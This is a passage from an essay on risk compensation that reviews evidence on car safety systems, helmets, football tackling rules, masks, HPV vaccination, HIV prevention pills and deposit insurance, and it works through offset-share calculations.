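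Like antilock brakes, electronic stability control gives drivers better control of the car, in this case by braking individual wheels to correct a skid. But it appears to have reduced almost every type of accident, so riskier driving in response to better control can't fully explain the poor record of antilock brakes.

### Airbags

There is less reason to expect drivers to compensate for airbags, but early insurance figures seemed to show that they did. Vrolix describes a 1992 study by Hoffer and Millner of 21 car models that had recently gained a driver's airbag. Relative to other cars, injury claims rose for 16 of the models and collision damage claims rose for 18.

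Peterson, Hoffer and Millner later extended the comparison to more models and years. In two of the four yearly comparisons, relative injury claims rose after airbags were introduced, and the other two showed no effect. They also examined fatal crashes in Virginia in 1993 and found that drivers of cars with airbags started an unusually large share of them. They concluded that people with airbags drove more aggressively, canceling the benefit to themselves and endangering others.

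Injury claims are a poor measure of that benefit. Airbags can cause bruises and burns while preventing deaths, so claims could rise even if people drove as before. These injuries do not explain the extra collisions, but a difference in who drove the cars might. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* (Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2003 reanalysis by Harless and Hoffer, which attributed the apparent harm to differences in who drove cars with airbags and found no evidence that airbags changed how people drove. Hoffer was one of the original researchers, so he was reversing his own earlier conclusion. Together with the Oslo comparison, the reanalysis leaves little support for the idea that airbags greatly change ordinary driving.

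### Driver-assistance systems

Newer safety systems take over some of the driver's work or warn of danger, so drivers can respond by paying less attention as well as by going faster. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set time gap behind the car ahead, is an early example. Vrolix describes a test-track experiment in which 18 drivers had to brake when they saw the brake lights of the car in front. With adaptive cruise control, they responded within a safe time about 33% less often. In a simulator study, four of twelve drivers hit the car ahead when the system failed, although they had driven no faster and no closer than usual, so measuring only speed and following distance would have missed the change.

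In another simulator, drivers approached a stationary line of cars, which the system could not detect. Drivers using the system braked too late and crashed more often than those without it, even though they had been told about its limits. The system offered no protection in that situation, so there was no safety gain for the added risk to offset.

Vertlib and colleagues looked for risk compensation across Israel in response to three systems that warn drivers when they drift out of their lane, get too close to the car ahead or approach a pedestrian. They matched the 2.6 million cars in their data, divided into 6,318 models, with the speeding tickets that police issued in 2018. Models with these systems had about 11 to 14% more speeding tickets, after the researchers allowed for distance driven, the number of cars of each model and the broad type of car.

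When Vertlib and colleagues added parking tickets to the analysis, the link with speeding appeared only among car models with many tickets. They concluded that warning systems encourage speeding among people already prone to breaking rules. This is plausible, but the data cannot show it directly because they describe car models, not individual drivers. The parking figure is also a total for each model, so popular models will have high figures even if their drivers are law-abiding.

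Vertlib and colleagues' analysis also did not adjust for a car's age or engine power. Cars with warning systems are usually newer, and the Ohio roadside study found that people drive newer cars faster. The extra tickets could therefore be due to the cars or their owners rather than the warnings. Tickets also don't show how many crashes the systems prevented, so the study can't be used to calculate an offset share.

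The most recent population-wide evidence is more encouraging. The 11 to 14% fall in accidents that Maheshri and Winston found already includes the effect of any added speed or inattention, so any compensation did not cancel the benefit. An earlier simulation, which Vertlib and colleagues cite, suggested that the systems might achieve only about half of their ideal effect but would still prevent 13 to 30% of crashes. The shortfall needn't come from riskier driving, since people also switch the systems off and the systems don't work everywhere.

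### Stock-car racing

Compensation seems to be much stronger among professional racing drivers. In *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, Sobel and Nesbit (2007) used records from NASCAR, the main American stock-car racing organization. They found that drivers raced more recklessly when their cars became safer, but not enough to cancel the safety gain.

In *"Rubbin' is racin'"* (2010), Pope and Tollison studied a restraint that stops a driver's head from snapping forward in a crash. NASCAR made such restraints compulsory in October 2001, eight months after the driver Dale Earnhardt died in a crash at Daytona. Pope and Tollison found that serious injuries to drivers almost disappeared after the rule, while the number of accidents per race rose. But NASCAR tracks also began to install energy-absorbing walls in 2002, so the restraints may not account for the whole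 drop in injuries.

Accidents can rise a lot even when the offset share is small. Suppose a restraint cuts the chance of serious injury in a crash by 80%, and drivers respond by taking more risks and crash 30% more often. Their overall risk of serious injury is then 0.2 × 1.3 = 0.26 of what it was, a fall of 74% instead of the expected 80%. They lose 6 of the 80 percentage points, so the offset share is only about 8%. The extra crashes mainly damage cars and harm people the restraint does not protect.

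The restraint reduces injuries but doesn't prevent accidents, so by the Oslo study's reasoning it should have produced little compensation. But racing drivers gain more from a little extra speed than taxi drivers and commuters do. A commuter who drives 20 miles at 60 mph and speeds up by 1% gets to work 12 seconds earlier, which is worth almost nothing. In a 500-mile race at an average of 150 mph, going 1% faster saves about two minutes, which is a lead of two laps on a 2.5-mile track.

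Very small gains can decide a race because prizes depend on finishing order. A driver who finishes a tenth of a second behind still loses. When crashes become less dangerous, each driver has a strong reason to attempt passes that seemed too risky before. If all of them do so, they may finish in the same order but with more wrecked cars. A similar problem could arise in races between AI developers.

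## Helmets and protective gear in cycling, skiing and contact sports

Hedlund's conditions suggest that most cyclists will compensate little for wearing a helmet, because they lack a racing driver's motive to trade protection for speed. However, one widely reported experiment suggested that wearing a helmet can make people take more risks even at a computer.

### Helmets in the laboratory

Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, told 80 people they were in an eye-tracking study. They randomly assigned 39 to wear the eye tracker on a bicycle helmet and 41 to wear it on a baseball cap, though the tracker recorded nothing. Each person then inflated 30 balloons on a screen. Every pump earned imaginary money, but the balloon would burst at a random point between the 1st and 128th pump, wiping out what it had earned. They measured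 risk-taking by the average number of pumps on balloons that did not burst.

People in helmets averaged 40.4 pumps and people in caps 31.1, a difference of 0.59 standard deviations. The helmet group also scored higher on a 40-point questionnaire about the desire for thrills and new experiences, with 23.2 against 18.8 for the cap group. Gamble and Walker suggested that wearing a helmet made people think unconsciously of protection. If so, people can respond to safety equipment without consciously thinking of it as safety equipment, which would contradict Hedlund's rule that they compensate only for measures they notice.

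The extra pumps were not reckless, though. If every bursting point is equally likely, a player who plans to stop after k pumps can expect to earn k × (1 − k/128), which is highest at 64 pumps. Both groups stopped too early to maximize their expected earnings, and a player aiming for 40 pumps would earn about 17% more on average than one aiming for 31.

Radun and Lajunen, in *Bicycle helmets and the experimenter effect*, point out that the experimenters knew the purpose of the study and who was wearing what, and that they fitted and adjusted the equipment themselves. They could have conveyed their expectations unintentionally. Gamble and Walker also did not report how they recruited the participants, who may have been students who knew about the university's helmet research. Radun and Lajunen can't show that either problem affected the results. But there is reason to suspect that something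 other than the helmet did, because the questionnaire produced a larger difference than the game, even though it measures a personality trait that a few minutes in a helmet should hardly change.

Schmidt, Kessler and colleagues (2019), in *Wearing a bike helmet leads to less cognitive control*, repeated the deception with 40 people who played a game for real money. Players chose between a gamble that paid 11 cents or nothing and a safer one with the same average payout. The helmet group did not make riskier choices overall, and the two groups scored almost identically on the thrill-seeking questionnaire. The helmet group's brain recordings did show less of a signal that Schmidt and colleagues associate with self-control. The study weakens Gamble and Walker's finding but does not refute it, because it used a different game and, with only 20 people in each group, had less than an even chance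 of detecting an effect as large as theirs.

### Helmets on the road

*Risk compensation and bicycle helmets* (Phillips, Fyhri and Sagberg, 2011) reports an experiment in which 35 volunteers cycled 0.4 km downhill, once with a helmet and once without. Those who usually wore helmets rode more slowly and felt in more danger without one. The others rode at the same speed both times. Phillips and colleagues took this as some support for the idea that regular wearers compensate for a helmet's protection by riding faster.

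Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues (2019), in *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour*, reject this interpretation, arguing that slowing down without a helmet is not evidence that putting one on makes people speed up. They are right about the people a helmet law would affect, who don't already wear helmets and did not ride faster with them in the experiment. Regular wearers did ride faster with helmets than without, but riding bareheaded may have felt strange to them. New wearers might need time to adjust, but a later Norwegian experiment gave them a chance to get used to helmets, and they still did not slow down when they took the helmets off.

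Esmaeilikia and colleagues reviewed 23 studies of helmets and risky behavior. Eighteen did not support risk compensation, three had mixed results, and two, both from Walker's laboratory, supported it. In ten studies, helmet wearers behaved more safely than other cyclists. In one of these, an American study of crashes, helmet wearers had 52% lower odds of being at fault.

This tally makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Only three of the studies observed the same riders with and without a helmet, and one of the others measured risk-taking by whether schoolchildren drank, smoked, bullied or skipped school. Two of the reviewers had also written critiques of Walker's work. In one of the studies with mixed results, from France, men who chose to wear helmets rode faster than other men (19.2 km/h versus 16.8), but only in places where cyclists were generally slow. There was no such difference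 among women. Vertlib and colleagues cite more recent research in which cyclists who always wore helmets reported more risky situations than those who never did.

A law that makes nearly everyone wear a helmet provides a better test, because helmet wearers are then less likely to be just the cautious riders. In the Australian state of New South Wales, helmet use among cyclists aged 16 and over rose from 25% in 1990 to 77% in 1991, after a helmet law took effect. Observers found that a slightly larger share of cyclists obeyed traffic rules. The law may have changed who cycled as well as how they rode, but these results don't suggest that new wearers became reckless.

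Compensation would have to be very large to cancel the protection helmets give. Büth, Barbour and Abdel-Aty (2023), in *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention*, summarize two large meta-analyses in which the odds of a serious head injury in a crash were 60% and 69% lower with a helmet. If the risk falls by about as much as the odds, riders would need to crash 2.5 to 3.2 times as often to lose the whole benefit. Like the crash-based figures for seat belts, these can't show whether helmets lead to more crashes. Research on helmet laws can capture that effect, and a meta-analysis of 21 such studies found fewer head injuries, especially serious ones, though some of that fall could come from people cycling less.

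### How closely cars pass

A helmet might also affect how other people behave. For *Drivers overtaking bicyclists* (2007), Walker rode 320 km in and around two English cities with a hidden distance sensor on his bicycle. He varied his distance from the edge of the road and whether he wore a helmet, and recorded 2,355 overtaking vehicles. Drivers passed about 8.5 cm closer when he wore the helmet, so their compensation added to his risk rather than their own. Earlier research had found that drivers consider helmeted cyclists more sensible and predictable, so they may have felt less need to leave room.

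*Bicycle Helmet Wearing Is Not Associated with Close Motor Vehicle Passing* (Olivier and Walter, 2013) re-analyzed the data. Adjusting for the rider's position, the city and the size of the vehicle reduced the difference in passing distance to 5.8 cm. Vehicles came within a meter, a common safety limit, in 5.2% of passes with the helmet and 4.1% without, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

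In their reply, *Bicycle helmet wearing is associated with closer overtaking by drivers* (2019), Walker and Robinson objected that sorting passes into "close" and "not close" discards most of the information, and that a slightly different limit reverses the conclusion. Olivier and Walter's own figures support the second point, because the difference was statistically significant with a limit of 1.5 or 2 meters. Their adjusted estimate for passes within a meter is also very imprecise, ranging from a 24% fall in the odds to a 68% rise. Olivier and Walter were mistaken to argue that the sample was too large and made a trivial effect look significant, because a large sample only makes small real differences detectable.

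Drivers in this study therefore probably passed slightly closer when Walker wore a helmet, but nobody has shown that this led to more collisions. His position on the road affected passing distance far more. Cars passed about 28 cm closer when he rode 1.25 m from the edge rather than 0.25 m. Radun and Lajunen add that Walker was the only rider and knew the hypothesis, so he may have ridden differently with the helmet on, perhaps by turning his head less often.

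A Serbian experiment with an electric bicycle gives only weak support to Walker's result. *British Study on Passing Clearance and Helmets*, a web page by the American helmet advocacy group BHSI, reports that vehicles in the Serbian study passed closer to riders with helmets. But Ivanišević, Trifunović and colleagues (2023) found in *Analysis and Determination of the Lateral Distance Parameters of Vehicles* that protective equipment had no significant effect of its own when they analyzed it together with the bicycle's speed and the type of vehicle.

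### Skiing and self-selection

Findings conflict on whether skiers who wear helmets go faster. Shealy and colleagues measured average speeds of 46 km/h for skiers with helmets and 41 km/h for those without. But in a survey by Scott and colleagues of about 1,800 skiers and snowboarders, helmet wearers said they went more slowly than others. Ruedl, Posch and colleagues (2019), in *Are Risk-Taking and Ski Helmet Use Associated with an ACL Injury*, describe earlier radar measurements of more than 500 people, in which self-described risk-takers went 8 km/h faster than the rest but were no more likely to wear a helmet.

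Self-selection could produce either result without anyone changing their behavior. Imagine 100 fast skiers who always go 50 km/h and 100 slow ones who always go 40. The average speeds depend on who buys the helmets:

| Who wears helmets | Average with helmet | Average without |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of fast skiers, 30% of slow | 46.7 km/h | 43.6 km/h |
| 30% of fast skiers, 60% of slow | 43.3 km/h | 46.4 km/h |

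The pattern in the first row looks like risk compensation, and is plausible when helmets are new and appeal mainly to people who ski hard. The second row looks like the opposite, which is plausible when helmets have become the normal choice for careful people, as they seem to be among cyclists in many countries.

Self-selection can also vary from day to day. A survey that Ruedl and colleagues cite found that people who sometimes wore a helmet liked thrills more than those who always or never wore one. Perhaps they put the helmet on for difficult runs, in which case they had decided to take a risk before putting it on.

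The same problem undermines a conclusion that Esmaeilikia and colleagues draw about cycling. They reason that if helmet wearers ride more carefully, helmets are probably more effective than crash studies suggest. But if careful people choose to wear helmets, their care, rather than the helmet, prevents the additional crashes.

In research by Ruedl's group, 25% of helmet wearers believed they skied faster or took more risks because of the helmet. A Swiss study by Bianchi (2011) found that people who started wearing helmets tended to be more willing to take risks, although age, sex and experience explained much more of the variation. Both findings rely on self-reports.

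Knee injuries can help test whether helmets make people ski more dangerously, because a helmet can't protect a knee. If they do, wearers should suffer more knee injuries. Ruedl and colleagues compared 82 skiers who had torn a knee ligament with 446 uninjured skiers. Self-described risk-takers had about five times the odds of injury, but helmet use made no significant difference. But only 24 of the 528 skiers had no helmet, so the study had little chance of detecting a difference.

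Hagel (2005) used a similar approach with 3,295 skiers and snowboarders in Quebec who had injuries below the neck. Helmet wearers were no more likely to have severe injuries or to have been going fast. Because the study included only injured people, it could not show whether helmet wearers had more accidents.

According to Ruedl and colleagues, an American study found that helmet use rose from 8% to 84% between the 1995/96 and 2011/12 ski seasons, while head injuries fell by 62%. Other research found that the total injury rate on ski slopes stayed level or fell over recent decades. Changes in skis and slopes also affect these figures, but the trends make it unlikely that helmets caused a large increase in accidents.

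### Head-first tackling in American football

American football is the clearest case of protective gear changing how people play. Players adopted hard plastic helmets in the 1940s and 1950s and later added face masks. Once a head-first collision no longer hurt much, players began to use their heads to block and tackle, and many coaches taught them to do it.

A helmet protects the skull but not the neck. When a player lowers his head, the neck loses its natural curve and forms a straight column behind the skull. If the top of the helmet then hits an opponent, the head stops while the body keeps moving, and the force can break the neck.

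Torg, Truex and colleagues (1979), in *The National Football Head and Neck Injury Registry*, compared injuries from 1971 to 1975 with figures that the neurosurgeon Richard Schneider had gathered for 1959 to 1963. The rates are per 100,000 players per season:

| Injury | 1959–63 | 1971–75 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding inside the skull | 3.39 | 1.15 | −66% |
| Death from a head injury | 1.58 | 0.92 | −42% |
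| Broken or dislocated neck | 1.36 | 4.14 | +204% |
| Permanent paralysis of all four limbs | 0.73 | 1.58 | +116% |

Torg and colleagues concluded that better helmets had reduced head injuries but encouraged a style of play that broke necks. The combined rate of deaths and paralysis rose from 2.31 per 100,000 players in the earlier period to 2.50 in the later one. If the two outcomes count equally, the harm slightly exceeded the benefit, so the offset share was above 100%.

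That calculation is rough because different people collected the two sets of figures, and the later researchers may have found a larger share of the cases. But more complete reporting would not explain why head injuries fell as neck injuries rose. Some doctors suspected that the helmet's back rim injured the neck by striking it when the head snapped backward. Torg's group studied films of the injuries and found that players had typically hit someone with the top of the helmet, which suggests that the cause was the way they tackled.

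In 1976, the rule-making bodies for college and high-school football banned players from deliberately ramming opponents with the helmet and from making first contact with the head when blocking or tackling. Torg and colleagues reported that cases of permanent paralysis fell from 34 in the 1976 season to 18 in 1977 and 5 in 1984.

The drop from 1976 to 1977 is weak evidence, because 1976 was unusually bad and 1977 was a return to the average of about 20 cases a year from 1971 to 1975. The later fall to a quarter of that average is much stronger evidence. Helmet standards also became stricter in the same period, but they were meant to protect the head, so they can't easily explain the fall in broken necks.

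It is less certain how the rule worked. Heck (1996) watched films of one high school's games and found that players made head-first contact in about two plays out of five, both in 1975 and in 1990. Officials rarely called the penalty. One school may not be typical, but the finding suggests that the ban made the worst collisions rarer without ending head-first contact. The rule may have worked more through coaches, who could no longer openly teach the technique, than through referees.

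### Rugby headgear and ice hockey visors

McIntosh, McCrory and colleagues (2009), in *Does Padded Headgear Prevent Head Injury in Rugby Union Football?*, randomly assigned teams of young players, about 4,000 players in all, to wear standard padded headgear, a thicker version or none. They found no difference in head injuries or concussions. Many players ignored their team's assignment, which would have hidden a modest effect.

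The simpler explanation is that thin foam does little to prevent concussion. Riskier play might instead have canceled a real benefit, since most headgear wearers in an earlier survey of schoolboys said it made them play more confidently.

In ice hockey, full face shields protect players from facial and dental injuries. Benson, Mohtadi and colleagues (1999) followed 642 Canadian university players for a season. Half the teams wore shields covering the whole face and half wore visors covering only the upper part. Compared with players in full shields, those in visors had 2.3 times the risk of facial cuts and almost 10 times the risk of dental injuries. If full shields had made players much more reckless, the players wearing them should have had more concussions and neck injuries, but the study found no significant difference in either. The researchers did not assign the shields at random, and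 neck injuries were too rare to rule out a small increase.

### Can rules prevent compensation?

Football helmets removed the pain that had discouraged players from hitting head-first, but left the neck exposed. A player who tackled head-first stopped opponents more effectively, and his coach and teammates rewarded him for it, which gave opponents reason to do the same. Bicycle helmets and full face shields in hockey didn't create this incentive, because a cyclist gains nothing from a head-first collision and a face shield doesn't make the face more useful for hitting opponents.

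This competition also made a rule useful, because a team that gave up head-first tackling on its own might have lost games, while a ban on everyone put no team at a disadvantage. Rule-makers could define the dangerous technique precisely, and it happened in view of referees and cameras. They could ban it without weakening the helmet's protection against head injuries.

Most other forms of compensation are harder to forbid than head-first hits in football. A skier who goes slightly faster because of a helmet breaks no rule, and neither does a driver who passes a cyclist 6 cm closer but still leaves more than a meter. Speed limits and minimum passing distances can restrain the most dangerous behavior, but people can still reduce the safety margin within those limits. Even the football ban relied on coaches and players changing the technique they had learned, because referees penalized only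 a small share of head-first hits.

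## Masks, HIV prevention and vaccines

Football's rule-makers could keep the helmet and ban head-first tackling, but health officials can rarely ban the risky behaviour, because nobody can police how close people stand in a queue or whether they use condoms. Some officials and critics who expected people to compensate have therefore been reluctant to support the protection itself. *Give PrEP a chance* (Rojas Castro, Delabre and Molina, 2019) traces this worry from the contraceptive pill in the 1950s through syphilis treatment, needle exchanges and the morning-after pill. More recently, it arose over face masks, the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), and two ways of preventing HIV, circumcision and a daily pill.

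### Face masks

In April 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) warned that masks could give the public a false sense of security and lead people to neglect handwashing and distancing. *Impact of community masking on COVID-19* (Abaluck, Kwong and colleagues, 2022) reports that some critics went further and predicted that masks would increase transmission overall. Such an increase would mean an offset share above 100%.

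*Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours*, the 2024 systematic review, covers 47 papers, of which the reviewers rated nine high quality, 33 medium and five low. They found no consistent evidence for or against compensation. The results depended on the behavior and on how researchers studied it, as these counts of studies show:

| Behavior and type of study | Less caution with masks | No change, or mixed | More caution with masks |
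|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a distance, laboratory experiments | 11 | 0 | 2 |
| Keeping a distance, field experiments | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Staying at home, before-and-after studies of mask rules | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Not touching the face, field and observational studies | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Washing hands, mostly surveys | 0 | 1 | 3 |

In most of the laboratory experiments, people said how near they would like to stand to a figure on a screen or in virtual reality. They could not catch anything from the figure, and they could guess what the researchers wanted to know. In five of the six field experiments, people faced a real risk of infection and did not know they were being studied, so these experiments are a better guide to behavior in public. One laboratory team also measured the distance people kept when masks were not a factor. People stood at about that distance from masked figures and farther away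 from unmasked ones, so they may have been keeping extra distance from unmasked figures rather than becoming less cautious around masked ones.

Two field experiments found opposite effects of masks on physical distance. In *Face masks increase compliance with physical distancing recommendations during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Seres, Balleyer and colleagues (2021) sent experimenters to join queues outside shops in Berlin in April 2020, with or without a mask, chosen by coin toss. The next person to arrive stood an average of 162 cm from a masked experimenter and 153 cm from an unmasked one. In *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, experimenters in Paris asked more than 4,500 pedestrians for directions in the summer of 2021. Pedestrians came 1 to 4 cm closer when the experimenter wore a mask.

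The Paris pedestrians who thought the mask made infection unlikely came 4 to 15 cm closer because of it. In a companion virtual-reality experiment, people whose sense of risk did not change came no closer. This is good evidence that people were compensating for lower risk, not just leaning in to hear speech muffled by a mask, but the effect was small. The Paris researchers calculated that even if a mask only halved the risk of infection and people came a full 15 cm closer, the mask would still reduce the risk. The calculation is only a rough check because they had to assume how quickly infection risk falls with distance.

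Abaluck and colleagues ran the largest experiment, in 600 Bangladeshi villages with about 340,000 adults. In half the villages, they gave out free masks and promoted their use. Mask-wearing rose from 13% to 42%, and the share of people keeping a distance from others rose from 24% to 29%. Crowds in public places were no larger. The promotion may have made people more careful in general, so the trial is better evidence about government programs that combine masks with advice than about masks alone. The team also found about 9% fewer infections with symptoms, but *Re-analysis on the statistical sampling biases of a mask promotion trial* disputes this figure because staff knew which villages had the masks, and the two groups ended up differing in size by about as much as in infections.

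The best evidence that people compensated for masks is about how much they went out. Yan, Bayham and colleagues (2021), in *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic*, used phone location data to compare American states and counties before and after they ordered people to wear masks. After the orders, people spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes at home on average and made more visits to restaurants. Suppose masks halve the risk per hour, and someone who used to spend four hours a day away from home adds 24 minutes. Exposure rises by 10%, so the total risk is 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.55 of what it was, and the offset share is 10%. The share would be higher if the extra time went on restaurant meals, since people take their masks off to eat. Yan and colleagues could not tell whether transmission rose or fell overall. Governments also changed other rules around the same time. The researchers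 adjusted for many of these influences, but some of the extra outings may have had other causes.

### The HPV vaccine

HPV spreads through sex and causes cervical cancer, so the vaccine works best when girls receive it before they become sexually active. Before the vaccine came into use, Bridget Maher of the Family Research Council, a conservative Christian group in the United States, warned that young women "may see it as a license to engage in premarital sex" (quoted in The Nation's *Virginity or Death*). Maher later told Christianity Today that the group had never opposed the vaccine.

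Comparing vaccinated girls with unvaccinated ones is unreliable because girls who choose vaccination may already behave differently. *Changes in (risk) behavior and HPV knowledge among Dutch girls* reports on 2,989 girls aged 16 and 17. The vaccinated girls had 19% higher odds of being sexually active, a gap that grew over two years, and were less likely to use a condom with a steady partner. These differences could reflect risk compensation, but the vaccinated girls also had slightly fewer lifetime partners. They were more likely to drink alcohol and use contraceptives too, which the vaccine is unlikely to explain. Nearly half the girls had dropped out by the final questionnaire.

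A Canadian study by Leah Smith, Linda Lévesque and colleagues largely avoided self-selection. As Lee describes in *HPV vaccine does not appear to increase risky sexual behaviour*, it compared girls in Ontario who reached eighth grade just before the province began vaccinating at school with girls who reached it just after, so whether a girl was offered the vaccine depended on her year of birth rather than her family. The researchers counted pregnancies and sexually transmitted infections other than HPV. The vaccine prevents neither, so its protection would not hide an increase caused by riskier behaviour. Medical News Today reports 10,187 pregnancies and 6,259 girls with infections, with no significant increase linked to vaccination. Only 51% of the eligible girls received all three doses, which makes a small change harder to detect.

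In *Effects of human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccination programmes*, Henschke, Bergman and colleagues (2025) reviewed six studies of sexual activity, most of which compared vaccinated and unvaccinated people. None found more sexually transmitted infections with vaccination, and they concluded with moderate certainty that the vaccine does not increase sexual activity. They also found that vaccination by the age of 16 cut the risk of cervical cancer by 80%. If cancer risk rises in proportion to exposure, a vaccinated girl would need five times the exposure to lose that benefit.

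### Circumcision

Circumcision removes tissue through which HIV can enter the body. In three randomized trials in South Africa, Kenya and Uganda in the 2000s, it cut men's risk of catching HIV by roughly 50 to 60%. Health researchers feared that circumcised men would feel safe enough to stop using condoms.

The men in these trials knew whether they had been circumcised, so the measured benefit already includes the effect of any change in their behavior. The men also received counseling about safer sex, which a busy clinic might not provide. Rojas Castro and colleagues conclude from later research that men did not change their behavior enough to reduce the benefit. Their exposure to HIV would have had to at least double to cancel it.

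### Pills that prevent HIV

Pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP) is a drug that people without HIV take to avoid catching it. It meets all of Hedlund's conditions for compensation, because users know they are taking it, feel safer, decide whether to use condoms, and in many cases would prefer not to. In 2015, after the WHO had recommended PrEP, *The Lancet HIV* published an editorial asking why countries were still waiting. Rojas Castro and colleagues quote a reply arguing that decision-makers needed to know more about users' responsibility to use condoms and about a possible rise in other infections.

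Blinded trials can't show how people act when they know they are protected. Half the participants take a dummy pill, and nobody knows who has the real one. Participants with an even chance of taking the dummy have little reason to give up condoms, and any who do are as likely to be in one group as the other. The trials can therefore supply the expected reduction used to calculate an offset share.

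Evidence is mixed on whether people take more sexual risks when they know they are taking the drug. One review that Rojas Castro and colleagues describe found no change in condom use or number of partners, even in follow-up studies in which everyone knowingly took the drug. But the people in those studies had already taken part in a trial and received counseling. Another review found signs that users used condoms less often and had sex without them with more partners, though perhaps only among men who already had sex without condoms. In interviews with 41 participants in PROUD, a British trial, about half said they had taken more risks since starting the drug.

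PROUD is the most useful test. It randomly assigned 544 gay and bisexual men and other people at high risk either to start PrEP at once or to wait a year, and everyone knew which group they were in. Those who started at once had 86% fewer HIV infections, a figure that includes the effect of any riskier behavior. Other sexually transmitted infections were about as common in both groups. Rojas Castro and colleagues argue that a proper trial of compensation would be unethical, because one group would have to believe the drug worked and the other that it did not. PROUD came close to such a trial without deceiving anyone, since only the group taking PrEP had reason to feel protected.

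Rojas Castro and colleagues also argue that a fall in condom use should not count as risk compensation unless PrEP prevents fewer HIV infections as a result. This confuses a change in behavior with its effect on safety. Someone who gives up condoms because of the drug is compensating, but may still be much safer. Suppose PrEP cuts the risk of HIV per encounter by 90% and a user has twice as many encounters without a condom. The user's risk of HIV is then 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 of what it was, and the offset share is 11%. The risk of gonorrhea or syphilis, which PrEP does not prevent, roughly doubles.

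Whether that is a bad trade depends partly on how much one values the benefits to users. In interviews, users described relief from a constant fear of HIV, and they also value sex without a condom, much as Peltzman's drivers value a faster journey. The other infections are mostly curable, while HIV requires treatment for life. But users can pass those infections on to partners, who did not necessarily agree to the extra risk.

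The number of sexually transmitted infections other than HIV among PrEP users can also be a misleading measure of risk compensation. PrEP clinics test people often and find infections that would otherwise go unnoticed. One modeling study suggested that this testing could reduce these infections overall if enough people took the drug. Rates were also rising around the world before PrEP existed. In one group of users, a quarter of the men had more than three-quarters of the infections, so a rising average may reflect the behavior of a minority.

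PrEP is a large gain for someone who rarely used condoms anyway. The danger is greater for a careful condom user who switches to the drug and then takes it irregularly, or stops without going back to condoms. Many people do stop taking it. Others may become less careful without ever using PrEP, because they hear that HIV has become easier to avoid. Rojas Castro and colleagues cite Holt and Murphy's term for this, community-level risk compensation, but report that new HIV infections fell as more people took PrEP.

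### Why most of the predictions failed

Fear of the particular disease was often a weak reason for people's caution. A columnist for *The Nation* ridiculed the idea that girls remain virgins to avoid a cancer they might get at 60. *Human Papillomavirus (HPV) Vaccination and Adolescent Girls' Knowledge and Sexuality* reports that vaccination made no difference to when girls in western Uganda intended to start having sex, a decision with many other influences. The prediction that vaccination makes girls less cautious about sex also seems to assume that they believe the vaccine protects them against sexually transmitted infections in general.

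Habit also affects risk compensation. All the PROUD interviewees had sometimes gone without condoms before they took PrEP, so they had less caution to give up. In another group of PrEP users, those who had planned to stop using condoms did not do so.

A safety measure can also remind people of the danger. BMJ's *Research Debunks “Promiscuity Objection” to HPV Vaccine* (2009) describes a survey in which 78% of girls agreed that the vaccination reminded them of the possible risks of sexual contact, while almost 14% thought it might lead them to take more risks. People are poor at predicting their own behavior, but an average could hide a real change in the behavior of a minority that size. For masks, the WHO's June 2020 guidance, *Advice on the use of masks in the context of COVID-19*, listed a reminder to take other precautions among the likely benefits and a false sense of security among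 the likely harms.

### The cost of a wrong prediction

That guidance was the WHO's first to advise governments to encourage the general public to wear masks. Abaluck and colleagues attribute the delay partly to the fear of false security and partly to a lack of randomized trials. Denmark and Norway waited longer, according to Seres and colleagues. *No evidence that mask-wearing in public places elicits risk compensation behavior*, a Dutch study that found no compensation among mask wearers, says only that such worries may have delayed protective measures. Nobody can say how many infections the delay caused, since that depends on how well masks work and how many people would have worn them.

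The harm from refusing or delaying the other measures is clearer. Brouwer, Delinger and colleagues (2019), in *HPV vaccination has not increased sexual activity or accelerated sexual debut*, note that some American parents refuse the vaccine because they think it will encourage sex. On Henschke and colleagues' figures, a girl who misses the vaccine is about five times as likely to develop cervical cancer as she would be with it. In PROUD, about 9 in every 100 people waiting for PrEP caught HIV each year, compared with about 1 in 100 of those taking it. Each year of delay therefore meant roughly eight avoidable infections per 100 people at such high risk.

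Several of these studies could have missed a modest amount of compensation, which would matter more where the protection is weak. An undetected 10% rise in exposure would only slightly reduce the benefit of a vaccine that cuts cancer risk by 80%. But if a mask rule would cut infections by only 10% if behavior stayed the same, a rise of about 11% in risky contact would cancel the gain (0.9 × 1.11 ≈ 1). Officials who introduce such a rule have good reason to monitor crowds and distancing afterward, as the researchers did in Bangladesh.

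## Deposit insurance and bank bailouts

Deposit insurance is a safety measure, like a vaccine or a better brake, that makes bank runs less likely. A bank lends out most of the money it takes in, so it cannot repay everyone at once. If depositors suspect trouble, each has a reason to withdraw before the cash runs out, and the rush can destroy a bank that would otherwise have survived. Insured depositors don't need to hurry. Acker and Jacewitz write in *A Method for Estimating the Price of Stablecoin Insurance* that deposit insurance has dramatically reduced the risk of bank runs.

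Insurance also creates moral hazard, because it moves a failed bank's losses from its depositors to the insurer. An insured bank may take more risk both because a run is less likely and because others will pay if its loans go bad.

### How a guarantee rewards risk

Suppose a bank has assets of 100, with 95 supplied by depositors and 5 by the owners. The owners' 5 is the bank's capital. The bank can make safe loans that will still be worth 100 in a year, or gamble on loans that will be worth either 110 or 90 with equal probability. Both choices are worth 100 on average. For simplicity, nobody charges interest.

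Uninsured depositors who see the bank gambling know they will get back only 90 if the loans do badly. To receive 95 on average, they will demand 100 if the loans do well. That leaves the owners with either 10 or nothing, an average of 5, which is the same as they would have earned from safe loans.

Insured depositors get 95 whether the gamble succeeds or fails, so they have no reason to demand more or to find out what the bank is doing. The owners keep 15 if the gamble succeeds and get nothing if it fails, an average of 7.5. That is 2.5 more than they would get without the gamble, and the extra comes from the insurer, which has to pay 5 half the time.

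The owners may even prefer loans that lose money on average:

| Loans | Value after a year | Owners' average, uninsured | Owners' average, insured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Gamble | 110 or 90 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Losing gamble | 108 or 86 | 2 | 6.5 |

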